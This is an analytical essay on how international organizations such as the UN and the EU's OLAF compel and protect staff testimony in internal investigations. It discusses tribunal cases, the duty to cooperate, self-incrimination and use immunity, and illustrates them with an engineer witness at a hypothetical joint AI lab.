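# Compelling and Protecting Staff Testimony to Internal Oversight in International Organizations

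## What internal oversight is and why it depends on staff testimony

Internal oversight is the work an organization does to audit, inspect and investigate itself. In an international organization such as the United Nations, an internal oversight office does most of this work. Its investigators look into suspected fraud, abuse of authority, harassment and other breaches of the rules. Most of the people they question are international civil servants, who work under the organization's own staff rules and owe their loyalty to it rather than to a national government. Because the investigators have no police powers, they rely on a duty in the staff rules to answer their questions and on a promise that nobody will suffer for answering.

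Some proposals for governing advanced AI would have several states build it together in a joint AI lab, whose premises and staff might well have the same immunities as those of the UN. The member states would then depend on the lab's own researchers to learn of a hidden safety problem, and the researchers would want to know what could happen to them, at work and with their governments at home, if they spoke up.

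### Why an international organization has to investigate itself

A company that suspects theft can call the police, who can ask a judge for a warrant. At the UN, the organization's immunities restrict both steps. Its premises and archives are inviolable under a 1946 convention, and its staff have functional immunity, which shields what they say and do in their official role from national legal process. The Secretary-General decides whether to waive a staff member's immunity, and must do so where it would impede the course of justice. The 2015 *Investigations Manual* of the UN Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) bars investigators from giving national police official records, or access to officials, without express authorization from the UN's lawyers, so in practice the police depend on what the organization agrees to share.

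Much of what oversight offices look for is not a crime. A manager who suppresses an awkward finding, for example, may break the staff rules without breaking any national law. *Strengthening the Investigations Function in United Nations System Organizations* (Fox, Münch and Othman, 2000) found that even where a crime was likely, many organizations were very hesitant to refer cases to national authorities. Officials interviewed for the report worried about bad publicity, the staff time needed to provide evidence and testimony, and having to make confidential material public. They also feared that an acquittal in a national court would undermine a good case for dismissal. Others said emphatically that the deterrent effect of a prosecution outweighed these concerns. One senior official recalled being surprised, on taking office, that staff who did wrong risked only losing their jobs.

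So the work falls to insiders, whose powers are limited. OIOS is not a law enforcement agency and, in the manual's words, "does not have subpoena or other coercive statutory powers". The US Office of Special Counsel, a national body that does similar work, may subpoena documents and testimony and require people to testify under oath, according to its *Are federal employees required to cooperate with OSC investigations?*. The bulletin that created OIOS, the United Nations' *Establishment of the Office of Internal Oversight Services* (1994), instead gave it a right of direct and prompt access to everyone working under the UN's authority and to all UN records. The head of OIOS can demand compliance from a manager who stalls, and must list every refusal in an annual report to the General Assembly, where all member states sit. The employment contract backs these powers, since a staff member who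 will not cooperate can face discipline.

Internal investigators can compel testimony only from people bound to the organization by a contract or some other undertaking. The United Nations' *Unsatisfactory conduct, investigations and the disciplinary process* (2017), the main administrative instruction for misconduct cases, covers staff members, including some on loan from other UN bodies, but not consultants, interns or experts on mission, who answer under their own terms of service. According to the OIOS manual, UN Volunteers must cooperate under an agreement with their programme, suppliers under the UN's general conditions of contract, and military observers and police officers under an undertaking that each of them signs, though their governments keep the power to discipline them. To interview a soldier in a national contingent, investigators need the consent of the soldier's command.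 They ask a contractor's management for permission when the contractor's terms give them no authority, and a bank or telephone company can refuse their requests.

The UN has limited power over former staff. They count as staff under the 2017 instruction, but the UN cannot impose disciplinary measures on them. It can withhold the estimated amount of a loss from the final payments of someone who leaves before the case is over, and it can refuse to rehire anyone who resigned during an investigation and will not cooperate with the investigation.

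### The bodies involved

OIOS investigates suspected misconduct in the UN Secretariat, including its field missions. The Secretary-General appoints its head for a single five-year term, after consulting member states and with the General Assembly's approval. The Secretary-General can remove the head only for cause and with the Assembly's approval. The office is operationally independent "under the authority of the Secretary-General" and also reports to the Assembly. The UN General Assembly's *Review of the implementation of General Assembly resolutions* (April 2025) reaffirmed the single term.

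The European Anti-Fraud Office (OLAF) investigates fraud and serious professional misconduct inside the institutions of the European Union, and fraud against EU money outside them. It works under *Regulation (EU, Euratom) No 883/2013* (2021). The European Commission appoints its Director-General, whose term a European Parliament summary of the 2013 reform describes as seven years and non-renewable. According to *The Protection of Fundamental Rights and Procedural Guarantees in OLAF Investigations*, the Director-General reports on investigations to the Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the Court of Auditors. A Supervisory Committee monitors the office, and since 2022 a Controller, whom the Commission also appoints, has handled complaints from people under investigation.

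The UN Ethics Office receives claims of retaliation, decides whether each is plausible enough to send to OIOS for investigation (a "prima facie case"), and recommends remedies. It does not investigate misconduct. Its head answers to the Secretary-General, who makes the appointment.

The Joint Inspection Unit (JIU) reviews practice across the UN system from outside the individual organizations. The General Assembly elects its inspectors in their individual capacities (Raja, 2018, *Improvements needed to whistleblower policies in UN system*). According to the staff magazine UN Today, the inspectors approve their own programme of work each year after taking suggestions from governing bodies and executive heads.

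Staff who dispute a decision go to a tribunal, since national courts are largely closed to them. The UN Dispute Tribunal (UNDT) hears cases first and the UN Appeals Tribunal (UNAT) hears appeals. The General Assembly appoints the judges of both, and only the Assembly can remove them. The Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), known as ILOAT, does the same work for dozens of other organizations. The International Labour Conference, the yearly assembly of ILO members, appoints ILOAT's judges. EU staff use the EU's own courts.

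An oversight office's independence from management matters a good deal to witnesses, who may be testifying about a manager. OIOS has strong independence on paper. Independence was weaker elsewhere when the JIU last examined it closely. Its *Review of the state of the investigation function* (Roscher, 2020) rated the independence of investigators across the UN system on 14 indicators and found inadequate safeguards against interference by management. It recommended, among other things, that governing bodies let oversight heads open investigations without the executive head's approval where they could not yet do so. It also found that responsibility for investigations was scattered among too many offices.

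Responsibility for investigations is also divided in the UN Secretariat. Under the 2017 instruction, OIOS may hand a case back to the "responsible official", usually the head of the department where the subject works. If that official thinks an investigation is warranted, he or she can appoint a panel, normally of at least two people with training or experience in workplace investigations. Panel members may be serving staff, so a witness can be questioned by colleagues her own department head picked.

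OIOS establishes facts and sends a report, but management makes every decision that follows from a witness's testimony until a case reaches the UNDT. According to UN Today, an Assistant Secretary-General for human resources decides whether to bring charges, and an Under-Secretary-General for management decides whether the evidence proves them and what the penalty should be. A staff member who receives a penalty has 90 days to challenge it before the UNDT.

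### Reporting, testifying and disclosing outside

The word "whistleblowing" covers several acts that oversight rules treat differently. Reporting means telling the organization, unprompted, about something that looks wrong. In internal oversight, testifying means answering an investigator's questions. Outside disclosure means telling someone outside the organization, such as a journalist, a national parliament or a prosecutor.

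UN staff have a duty both to report misconduct and to testify about it. In practice, the employee has to initiate a report, while an investigator initiates testimony. An employee who never reports what she knows runs little risk, because few people can prove that she knew it. But if an investigator summons her by name and she refuses to testify, her refusal goes on the record. Staff can also report to OIOS anonymously, whereas a witness is known to the investigator who interviews her.

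Protection only partly follows these distinctions. Under the UN Ethics Office's *Protection against retaliation*, reporting misconduct and cooperating with an authorized audit or investigation are both "protected activities", for which retaliation is forbidden. A report must rest on information that supports a reasonable belief that misconduct occurred, and must be made within six years of learning of the matter, while a witness qualifies by cooperating. Someone who reports outside the organization is protected only under "very specific and limited conditions".

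Testimony before a UN tribunal is not a protected activity under this policy, though retaliation for it may still be misconduct under other rules. An employee who tells OIOS what she saw can use the Ethics Office's procedure if she suffers retaliation for doing so. If she repeats her account to a UNDT judge a year later and suffers retaliation for that testimony, she has to seek protection elsewhere.

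Oversight rules also distinguish the subject of an investigation, whose conduct is in question, from witnesses, meaning anyone else the investigators interview. EU law calls the subject the "person concerned". The distinction exists because an investigation can end the subject's career. Before or at the start of the interview, OIOS investigators must tell subjects that they are under investigation and for what. Witnesses have fewer rights in the interview because they are thought to have less to lose.

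That theory weakened slowly in Europe. OLAF's first regulation, in 1999, had procedural guarantees for persons concerned but none for witnesses. The 2013 regulation gave witnesses guarantees, including the right to avoid incriminating themselves. It also has safeguards for when evidence emerges during an interview that a witness may be a person concerned. The 2020 amendments strengthened the protection of whistleblowers.

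### A withheld test result

Suppose an engineer at an international organization knows of a failed safety test that her supervisor left out of the report to the member states. The investigators can get the test log, the drafts and the office e-mail fairly easily, since these belong to the organization. The log shows that the test failed, and the drafts show who deleted the line.

None of this shows why the supervisor deleted the line. He may have believed that a sensor was faulty, wanted to meet a deadline, or been following an instruction from above. The reason determines whether the deletion was an error of judgement or serious misconduct, and the engineer was in the room when the supervisor explained it.

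The rules of evidence make her account hard to replace. Documents of this kind are only circumstantial evidence of his motive, so investigators would need enough of them to rule out innocent explanations. To dismiss a staff member, the UN needs clear and convincing evidence, which the UNAT defined in *Molari* (2011) as proof that the facts are "highly probable". Testimony from a colleague who heard the engineer's story over lunch would not be an adequate substitute, because OIOS treats hearsay with caution and gives it limited weight.

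The supervisor writes her performance appraisal, and her contract may run out in the spring, so she will want to know whether she can refuse to testify, who will read what she says, and what anyone will do for her if the contract lapses. If she is on secondment, a temporary posting from an employer at home to which she expects to return, she also has to worry about her career there. If she signed the report, an honest answer about what she knew could change her from a witness to a subject of the investigation.

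Compulsion gives her some protection. An engineer who volunteers the story has chosen to accuse her boss, and her colleagues may hold it against her. If she had to answer, she can tell them so, and if the investigators interview the whole team, the interview alone doesn't single anyone out. A duty to answer also removes the easiest way to pressure her, which is to suggest quietly that she need not talk to the investigators.

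The same duty means she can no longer stay silent, which was her safest course. She now risks discipline if she refuses and the supervisor's anger if she complies, at a time she did not choose. Her excuse also protects her less than it seems to, because explaining why she spoke does not hide what she said. If only the two of them were in the room when the supervisor gave his reasons, and those reasons appear in the investigators' findings, he will know that she supplied them.

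## The duty to answer investigators

An engineer who works for the UN has no right to refuse an investigator's questions about her supervisor, even if a truthful answer would lead to her own dismissal. If she worked for an EU institution, she could decline to incriminate herself but would otherwise have to cooperate. US courts have developed a third approach, under which public employees can lose their jobs for refusing to answer, but prosecutors may not use their compelled answers against them.

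### What the UN rule requires

UN staff members' duty to answer investigators comes from rules at three levels. The General Assembly adopts the staff regulations, the Secretary-General issues staff rules to apply them, and administrative instructions set out the procedure. Staff regulation 1.2(r) requires staff to respond fully to requests for information from officials authorized to investigate possible misuse of funds, waste or abuse. Staff rule 1.2(c) is broader, requiring staff to report any breach of the organization's rules to the officials responsible for acting on it and to cooperate with "duly authorized audits and investigations" on any subject. Section 6.2 of the 2017 administrative instruction on misconduct cases repeats the duty to cooperate and adds that failing to do so may be misconduct.

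The instruction still applies. The United Nations' *Compendium of disciplinary measures* (2026), which the head of human resources approved in August 2026, refers staff to it for the current procedure.

Under section 6.2, staff must hand over any records, documents, computer equipment or other information that investigators request, if it is under the organization's control or the staff member's. The section makes no exception for personal property, so it seems to cover a private phone with work messages on it. The main exception protects four offices that staff consult in confidence: the Ethics Office, the ombudsman, the staff legal assistance office and the medical service. Investigators normally have no access to these offices' confidential records and must remove any they find by accident.

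Section 6.18 allows an adverse inference, which means treating a person's silence or refusal as evidence against them. It has four grounds:

- The staff member misses an interview without a satisfactory explanation.
- The staff member gives false information, or omits or withholds something material.
- The staff member relies, during the disciplinary process, on something that he or she failed to tell the investigators, and has no satisfactory explanation for the omission.
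- The staff member refuses to provide information or documents that he or she has or could reasonably obtain.

The third ground resembles the caution that police in England give suspects, which warns that it may harm their defence if they do not mention something they later rely on in court. Unlike an English suspect, who commits no offence by staying silent, a UN staff member who does so also breaches the duty to cooperate.

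The instruction does not specify how much weight to give an inference. The UN still has to prove its case, but only on the balance of probabilities if the penalty is less severe than loss of employment. An inference is mostly a risk to subjects, since a witness has no charge to answer. A witness instead risks being charged with failing to cooperate.

### Where compulsion stops

The instruction excludes consultants, interns, individual contractors and "gratis personnel", people whom governments and other outside bodies lend to the UN without charge. Other UN bodies' rules differ in scope. The instruction on personnel misconduct from UNOPS (2025), the UN's project services agency, covers individual contractors, interns and volunteers as well as staff.

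The duty also weakens when someone leaves the organization. According to the United Nations compendium, human resources typically closes a case if the person retires or resigns before it is finished, unless continuing is in the organization's interest. The main remaining sanction is a bar on re-employing people who resign and will not cooperate. This bar is now in section 6.15 of the United Nations' *Staff selection system* (2025), in force since October 2025.

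Human resources also puts a note in the person's file, after giving them a chance to comment, so that it will learn if they return to the UN or join another organization in the UN system. If they join another organization, the UN may send the case there. If the UN cannot finish a case because the person does not cooperate, it also has a right to recover the financial loss.

These measures have gaps. The bar applies to people who resign, so as worded it does not affect someone whose fixed-term contract expires during an investigation. Human resources writes the note only about the subject of a report, so a witness who resigns to avoid an interview may leave without a note on her file, unless someone reports her refusal as misconduct. A bar on re-employment matters only to people who want to come back, so an engineer with offers from private companies has much less reason to fear it than an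 administrator with fifteen years in the UN system.

### A refused interview

A staff member known as AAA lost his job partly for refusing an interview. He won his case at the United Nations Dispute Tribunal in *Applicant v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2021), but lost at the United Nations Appeals Tribunal in *AAA v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2022).

AAA worked for the UN peacekeeping mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and belonged to a prayer group that a colleague led. In July 2017 the colleague received a summons from a local court, and AAA went there with him. The colleague's lawyer told them that a woman in the group had accused the colleague of raping her daughter, a minor. AAA then attended meetings where the colleague's side and the girl's family negotiated a payment to end the matter, and he fetched the colleague's chequebook. He did not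 report the allegation to the mission.

OIOS interviewed AAA as a witness in December 2017. It later opened an investigation into his own conduct and, in October 2018, invited him to an interview as a subject. He was on certified sick leave until 10 January 2019. He replied that he was ill, had already given an interview and had nothing to add. He ignored two further reminders.

Under section 6.20 of the instruction, investigations normally continue during certified sick leave, subject to consultation with the UN's medical service. The medical service told OIOS that it saw no obstacle, and OIOS set the interview for 3 January. AAA declined the day before, and OIOS finished its report on 31 January without the interview. A year later the UN separated him from service for failing to report the allegation and for refusing the interview without justification. He did not get the payment that staff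 usually receive on termination.

The UNDT judge rescinded that decision and set compensation of twelve months' salary as the alternative to reinstatement. In his view, a person who only hears of misconduct second-hand has no duty to report it. He also thought a doctor should have examined AAA, or at least spoken to him, before calling him fit for an interview. More than a year had passed since the original events, and the judge asked what difference it would have made to wait until January.

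The UNAT reversed on every point. It found nothing in the rules that limits the reporting duty to first-hand knowledge. Staff must report even "concerns or suspicions" of sexual abuse by a colleague, and AAA had sat through the settlement talks. The instruction also did not require the medical service to examine him. He had given a second reason for staying away, unrelated to his health, and had never offered another date. The UNAT said he could not refuse several invitations and then complain that OIOS had not heard him. It also held that subjects have no right to an interview, because due process rights apply in full only once the disciplinary process begins.

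The UNDT judge's question about waiting was reasonable. AAA's sick leave ended three weeks before OIOS closed its report, and the UNAT did not explain why investigators could not have tried again. It treated the choice as within the administration's discretion.

The UN imposed one penalty for two breaches, so the case does not show what the penalty would be for refusing an interview alone. The aggravating factor was AAA's part in keeping the allegation quiet. The compendium is also of little help, because it sorts cases into nineteen types, including failure to report misconduct, but has no separate type for failure to cooperate.

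AAA gave his first interview as a witness, under a duty to cooperate, and described his part in the meetings. The UNAT then relied on that account as evidence that he had known enough to report.

### An incomplete answer

Joseph Brown attended his interview, but the UN punished him for what he left out. Brown, a security officer, spent part of the 2020 COVID-19 lockdown in Entebbe, Uganda, with other staff of a UN mission who could not return to their posts. His tasks included keeping a list of where they were staying. One of them, conduct and discipline officer Francis Fultang, claimed the cost of a hotel while living in rented apartments. The UN later dismissed Fultang and ordered him to repay up to $17,213.

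The United Nations Appeals Tribunal's *Joseph Brown v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2025) records that OIOS interviewed Brown under oath as a witness on 10 March 2021. He said he did not have enough information to say where Fultang had lived during the lockdown, and asked for time to consult his records. A week later he sent reports that gave the hotel as the address. In April OIOS told him he was now a subject. At his second interview he admitted he had visited Fultang's apartments, collected him from home and attended a party there. The UN gave him a written censure and reduced his pay by two steps within his grade.

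Brown won before the UNDT, which considered him cautious rather than deceptive. It noted that he had said little when asked open questions but had answered specific ones, and that checking addresses was not part of his job. Brown said that the first interview had lasted a few minutes and consisted of two questions.

The UNAT restored the penalty in October 2025. It held that a witness must give a "full, truthful, and accurate account" of what he knows, to the best of his recollection. This duty comes from being a staff member, so the limits of Brown's job were irrelevant. The judges accepted that people forget things, but did not believe that Brown had forgotten repeated visits and a party within a year. They also held that the UN did not have to show that he meant to help Fultang commit fraud, because it had not charged him with that.

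*Brown* leaves witnesses little room to hold back information. The charges against Brown included giving "vague and evasive statements", so a witness cannot safely wait for the investigator to ask exactly the right question. The UNAT also treated his later admissions as a sign that his first answers were deliberately incomplete. A witness who withholds something and later corrects the record may therefore provide the proof of her own misconduct. Because the penalty was less severe than separation, the UN had to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities.

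### The EU rule

EU law combines a duty to cooperate with a limited right to silence. Article 4(2)(b) of the EU's OLAF regulation allows the office to request written and oral information from officials, including in interviews. The duty to answer comes from each EU institution's own rules. Article 4(7) requires every institution to adopt a rule obliging its staff to cooperate with OLAF and supply it with information. Article 9(2) gives everyone interviewed, whether witness or subject, the right to avoid self-incrimination.

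That right covers only what might incriminate the speaker, so an official cannot use it to protect a colleague or avoid an awkward conversation. It also does little to keep documents from investigators, since OLAF has immediate and unannounced access to relevant data that the institutions hold. OLAF may also inspect private devices, but only to the extent that staff use them for work, and only where it has reasonable grounds to suspect that their content is relevant. These conditions are much stricter than the open wording of the UN instruction.

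Article 9(2) also covers a witness who begins to look like a suspect. OLAF must end the interview, tell her about her new rights and, if she asks, give her a copy of the record of her earlier statements. It may not use those statements against her until she has had a chance to comment on them. Under this rule AAA could have commented on his first interview, but OLAF could still have used it against him. Article 9 does not settle whether an institution may draw an adverse inference when someone declines to answer.

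The duty to report wrongdoing is stricter than the duty to answer investigators. Under Article 22a of the Staff Regulations, which set the terms of employment of EU officials, officials must report without delay any facts they learn in the course of their duties that suggest fraud, corruption or a serious breach of professional obligations. They may tell a superior or go directly to OLAF, which must then tell them whether it will open an investigation. Under Article 86, officials and former officials can be disciplined for any failure to meet their obligations, whether deliberate or negligent.

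An official can therefore break the rules by keeping quiet before anyone interviews her. Article 22a has no express exception for facts that would incriminate the person reporting them, and the right in Article 9(2) belongs to people OLAF interviews. Someone who took part in a fraud may decline to describe her own role to OLAF, but her institution could still try to discipline her for not reporting the others.

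### Silence before the ILO tribunal

Staff of many other international organizations have neither the EU's rule nor a clear judgment to rely on. *Investigation and Disciplinary Procedures* (Dhinakaran, 2018), a workshop paper for a federation of staff associations, reviewed ILOAT's case law. The tribunal had held that general principles of law bind international organizations, but it had not ruled on whether those principles include a right against self-incrimination. Most organizations' rules require full cooperation from subjects and witnesses alike.

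Staff can still argue for such a right from ILOAT's decisions. ILOAT requires investigators to presume a subject innocent, and Dhinakaran argued that forcing the subject to supply the evidence is incompatible with that presumption. She also relied on a judgment of the UN Administrative Tribunal, which the UNDT and the UNAT have since replaced. The judges called it "simply intolerable" to make a person collaborate, without due process, in proceedings against his own interests. In her view, ILOAT should defer to that judgment unless it had already decided the point differently.

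Her argument is weaker now than it was in 2018. In *AAA* the UNAT took nearly the opposite view of due process during investigations and upheld a penalty for refusing to attend. An ILOAT judge looking to the UN for guidance today would find both positions, and the more recent one favours the employer.

Practice elsewhere is closer to the UN's rule. In one case before the World Bank Administrative Tribunal, the Bank had told a staff member under investigation that he must make himself available for interviews and respond "meaningfully" to questions. In another, the allegations against a staff member included refusing to cooperate with investigators.

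### The argument over a strict duty

The European Patent Office, an intergovernmental body outside the EU, considered arguments for and against a right to silence when it rewrote its rules. It had consulted three outside experts, two of whom held senior posts in the investigation offices of other international organizations. The experts warned that such a right might significantly weaken efforts against fraud and harassment, and would protect perpetrators at the expense of victims.

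The European Patent Office's *Revision of the Service Regulations* (2017) gives further reasons for a strict duty. One is that an organization has no police powers, so it has no other way to learn what a silent employee knows. Another is that employees, unlike people who face a criminal charge, take their jobs freely and accept duties of loyalty in return. According to the document, national courts in Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom have held that the right to silence does not apply when an employer investigates.

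The European Patent Office proposed a right for staff to remain silent where answering would incriminate them or close family members. It took the wording from the rules of the European Commission's disciplinary office. Some of those it consulted had asked for the right, and its management was willing to grant it while recording the experts' objections.

Opponents of a strict duty focus on how it affects the subject of an investigation. According to Dhinakaran, subjects can admit facts that establish their own misconduct, lie, or refuse to answer and face discipline. UN Today also criticized the UN instruction, under which subjects have no right to silence, no lawyer in the interview and no chance to cross-examine witnesses. Some of these cases involve conduct that national police would treat as a crime. Mistakes are also hard to undo because, according to the magazine, the UN has never reinstated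 anyone it wrongly terminated.

The comparison with private employers helps the experts' case less than it seems to. An employee in Germany who loses her job for refusing to answer can take her employer to a national labour court, whereas a UN staff member has to go to the organization's own tribunals, which deferred heavily to management's choice of procedure and penalty in *AAA* and *Brown*.

The argument from weak powers is better, but it applies more to witnesses than to subjects. An organization's most severe penalty for silence is usually dismissal. A subject who would lose his job by confessing risks little more by refusing to answer, so the duty gives him hardly any reason to tell the truth. An innocent witness who would prefer to stay out of trouble has a job to lose and nothing to confess, so a strict duty probably makes her talk. A right that covers only self-incrimination would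 not let her refuse, so investigators would lose nothing in her case. The difficult cases are witnesses who know a great deal because they were involved.

### Use immunity

Use immunity bars the use of compelled answers to punish the person who gave them. Its best-known source in employment is *Garrity v. New Jersey*, a 1967 US Supreme Court case. State officials were investigating police officers suspected of fixing traffic tickets. They warned the officers that prosecutors could use their answers, that the officers could refuse to incriminate themselves, and that anyone who refused could lose his job. The officers answered, and prosecutors used some of the answers to convict them of conspiracy.

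The Supreme Court overturned the convictions. It reasoned that a choice between losing one's livelihood and incriminating oneself is not free, so the answers were coerced and prosecutors could not use them. A year later, in *Gardner v. Broderick*, the Court explained that public employers may still dismiss an officer who refuses to answer specific questions about his official duties, provided they do not make him give up his protection against prosecution. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), which concerned grand jury witnesses, the Court held that immunity must also cover evidence that prosecutors find by following up the compelled answers. If prosecutors later charge the witness, they must prove that their evidence came from an independent source.

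American public employers can therefore require answers and still discipline staff. An officer who admits under compulsion that he fixed tickets may avoid prison, but his department can dismiss him for what he admitted.

An international organization could not simply copy *Garrity*, because its staff mostly fear discipline, and functional immunity already gives them some protection from prosecution over their official work. To reassure a witness, the organization would have to promise not to use her answers in its own disciplinary process. Neither the UN instruction nor the OLAF regulation contains such a promise.

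The organization would also struggle to promise anything about prosecution, because its internal rules do not bind national courts. It could promise to keep the interview record in its inviolable archives and not disclose any of it. But the Secretary-General sometimes has to waive a staff member's immunity, and a government that wanted to prosecute would press for both the waiver and the record.

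Even when use immunity works, it can make a later case against a guilty employee harder to bring. She may confess as much as possible so that any such case looks as if it came from her own answers. Investigators can limit this risk by collecting and dating the documents before the interview, and by offering immunity only to selected witnesses on specific subjects. The promise also has to exclude lies, or it would protect false testimony.

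### The engineer who signed the report

Suppose the engineer from the earlier example signed the report to the member states, knowing that her supervisor had deleted the line about the failed safety test. Investigators ask her why he did it. He told her his reason when they were alone, so she cannot repeat it without revealing that she knew about the deletion when she signed.

At the UN, she has to answer. If she tells the truth, she could be charged with signing a misleading report and with not reporting the omission. The UNAT treats an employee's attitude as one factor relevant to the penalty, so frankness might help her, but the instruction doesn't guarantee leniency. If she refuses to answer, she faces a charge of failing to cooperate, and investigators may treat her silence as evidence against her.

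Under the strict duty, her safest course may be to lie, which gives her the same interest as the supervisor she could expose. Brown's messages and his colleagues' accounts contradicted him, but only the supervisor could contradict her, and he has strong reason not to. If both say the sensor was faulty, investigators may never learn otherwise.

Under the EU rule she has less reason to lie, because she can decline to say anything that would incriminate her. But the supervisor's explanation and her own knowledge are parts of the same conversation, so a right to withhold what she knew will often let her withhold his explanation too. OLAF would then have only the documents, which do not show his motive. Her refusal would also suggest that she had something to hide, even if nobody could formally hold it against her. And if other evidence later showed what she had known, her institution could still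 discipline her under Articles 22a and 86 for keeping quiet.

If use immunity extended to discipline, she could describe the whole conversation. Investigators would learn why the supervisor deleted the result, which would be hard to find out otherwise. They might still be able to discipline her for signing, since her signature was in the file before she spoke, but they would need to prove from other sources that she knew what was missing. The supervisor would argue that she had blamed him to save herself, so investigators would want to check her account against the drafts and e-mails. If the deletion turned out to have been her idea, they would have protected the wrong person.

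That risk is probably worth taking when other people's safety depends on knowing why the result disappeared. The UN's strict duty makes it easier to punish the engineer for her part, but only if she tells the truth or someone catches her lying. Investigators who wanted to use immunity would have to offer it before her first interview, because a promise of immunity that doesn't cover lying is of little use to a witness who has already lied.

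## The interview and who learns what was said

A UN witness attends the interview alone and normally leaves without a copy of what she said. OLAF's rules give a witness slightly more notice and allow the interview to end if she comes under suspicion. In both systems, her account then goes to people she did not choose, and if it leads to charges, the accused will usually see some version of it.

### A UN interview

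Sections 6.7 to 6.10 of the United Nations instruction on misconduct cases govern the interview and set no minimum notice. A subject might not get written notice of the allegation until the interview starts, and the instruction does not require investigators to tell a witness anything in advance. The engineer who knows about the deleted test result could get a call in the morning and be interviewed that afternoon. She would then have little time to reconstruct a conversation from last year, and Joseph Brown's case showed that a vague answer can harm the person who gives it.

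An interviewee may not bring a lawyer or anyone else, except a "support person" if she has special needs, such as being under 18. The support person may help the interview run but may not argue for her. Investigators decide whether she needs an interpreter.

A subject may bring an observer, who must be a staff member and stay silent. Investigators will remove an observer who speaks or even gestures. The observer may take handwritten notes but must give the investigators a copy. According to Dhinakaran, ILOAT has upheld a similar rule of silence in another organization. Dhinakaran suggests that an observer with relevant knowledge can ask at the end to give evidence as a witness. Even a silent observer can later confirm what the investigators asked and how they asked it. A witness has no observer, so if she complains that investigators bullied her, she has only her own word and whatever they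 recorded to support her.

Only the investigators may record the interview. If they do not record it digitally, they write a synopsis, a statement or a list of questions and answers for the interviewee to sign. She can correct it first and add comments, including on how they treated her. If she will not sign, they note any reasons she gives. She is not normally entitled to keep a copy.

The instruction does not extend this right of review to digitally recorded interviews. If the case may lead to discipline, investigators transcribe the interviews with the subject and key witnesses and summarize the rest. A minor witness's account can therefore reach human resources as an investigator's summary that she has never read, along with a copy of the recording. A nervous witness might feel safer with a recording because misquotes can be checked against it, but a written record lets her correct a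 badly worded answer the same week.

The subject gets a copy of any digital recording or written record of the interview and has two weeks to send in a further statement and documents. The instruction gives a witness none of this. If investigators call her back six months later, she will have to rely on memory while they consult her first account. She could write down what she remembers as soon as she leaves, but her duty to hand over documents on request seems to cover those notes.

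### An OLAF interview

Under Article 9 of the European Union's OLAF regulation, a witness gets at least 24 hours' notice of an interview and a person concerned gets at least ten working days, though either can agree to less. OLAF can also shorten both periods if it gives reasons for urgency, but a person concerned must still get at least 24 hours. The regulation sets no such minimum for a witness, and neither period applies to statements that OLAF takes during an on-the-spot inspection. In an ordinary case, the engineer would have one night to check her calendar and old e-mails.

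OLAF's invitation to interview a person concerned must list his rights, including the right to assistance from a person of his choice, who need not be a colleague. The regulation states that right only for persons concerned, and *The Protection of Fundamental Rights and Procedural Guarantees in OLAF Investigations*, written by two OLAF staff members, does not list it among witnesses' rights. A witness therefore cannot count on having someone with her at an OLAF interview. She may decline to incriminate herself, and she may speak any official EU language, although OLAF can require officials to use one they know thoroughly.

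OLAF must draw up a record of every interview and let the interviewee approve it or add observations. She can therefore correct mistakes whether or not anyone made a recording, while at the UN her chance to do so depends on whether there is one. Only a person concerned receives a copy of OLAF's record.

OLAF and the UN differ most when a witness's own answers begin to implicate her. OLAF must then end the interview. To question her again, it has to send a new invitation, normally with ten working days' notice, and she can bring someone to help her. The UN instruction does not oblige investigators to stop. OIOS did call both AAA and Brown back for separate interviews as subjects, but a UN witness who starts to worry halfway through an interview can't cite a rule that requires investigators to end it. OLAF's rule also has a weakness, because the investigators decide when a witness has become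 a possible suspect. They have some reason to decide late, since stopping normally gives her two weeks to prepare.

Persons concerned can complain to the Controller of procedural guarantees, who serves a single five-year term and takes no instructions from OLAF. They must complain within one month of learning of the problem, and no later than one month after the investigation closes. If the Controller finds a breach, OLAF has 15 working days to fix it. If OLAF's answer is unsatisfactory, the Controller recommends a remedy, such as repeating an investigative step or amending the report. OLAF's Director-General can reject the recommendation but must give the main reasons. The investigation continues in the meantime.

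The first Controller, Julia Laffranque, took office in September 2022. By the end of 2023 she had received 31 complaints and declared 11 inadmissible, mostly because they were late. She found no breach in 13, and in two others OLAF accepted her invitation to resolve the complaint. The office is new and these numbers are small, so they can't be used to judge whether OLAF's interviews are mostly fair or whether one month is too short to build a case.

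A witness who thinks OLAF mistreated her cannot use this procedure. She has to complain to OLAF's Director-General, who is responsible for the investigation. The European Ombudsman, who is independent of OLAF, also takes complaints of maladministration. The Controller may ask witnesses for explanations while looking into someone else's complaint, but the regulation, unusually, lets them refuse.

### Where the testimony goes

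Section 10.1 of the United Nations instruction makes all information from a case confidential, from the first report to the end of the disciplinary process. Breaching that confidentiality can be misconduct. The section has two broad exceptions. Officials may exchange the information during investigations and in the course of their duties, and OIOS and other departments may use it for the reports they owe to the General Assembly and member states. Neither exception requires anyone to leave out names. A witness may worry most about the reports to member states if her own government would dislike what she said.

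Her name can escape at several points:

- People who report misconduct should list potential witnesses, and they may send the report to the head of the subject's department with a copy to OIOS. The department head may therefore have the engineer's name before any investigator does.
- If OIOS hands the case back, the department head may question the subject and his colleagues before any investigation starts. A careless question can reveal what someone has already said.
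- When investigators interview the subject, they describe the alleged misconduct to him in front of his observer, who works for the same organization and is taking notes.
- A panel that the department head appointed sends its report and supporting documents back to the department head. If OIOS finds evidence of wrongdoing, it sends human resources its report with every interview record and recording.
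- If human resources brings charges, the accused receives the investigation report and the relevant supporting documents. He also gets any new information that human resources gathers afterwards.
- If the UN passes the case to the accused's next employer in the UN system, all the supporting documents can go with it.

Section 8.3(c) allows the UN to redact the accused's copy to protect its own interests or those of its staff, including their safety. Redaction protects a witness best when many others saw the same thing, so it does little for the engineer, who was the only person to hear the supervisor's explanation. Smaller details can also identify a witness, such as an e-mail that went to two people or a phrase she often uses. To hide the engineer's identity fully, the UN would have to redact the explanation itself, and the supervisor could not then respond to it.

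Investigators can sometimes avoid this problem by getting the same fact from another source. If they ask the supervisor an open question about the deletion and he gives the same reason, they can cite him instead of her. An organization can also gather safety information without tying it to any one person, but this works better for finding a problem than for proving a charge against someone.

The UN can also put the accused on paid leave if officials decide that he might intimidate the witness or retaliate against her. He would still know who she was, but he would no longer work near her.

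The witness may never learn how the case ended, because the instruction gives staff no general right to information about an investigation or its result. Even someone who reported the misconduct has little standing. FICSA's *Tip and Information Newsletter September 2020* (2020) explains that ILOAT regards that person as a witness in the disciplinary process, not a party to it. A witness who does not know whether the UN has cleared or dismissed her supervisor will find it hard to judge how careful she needs to be.

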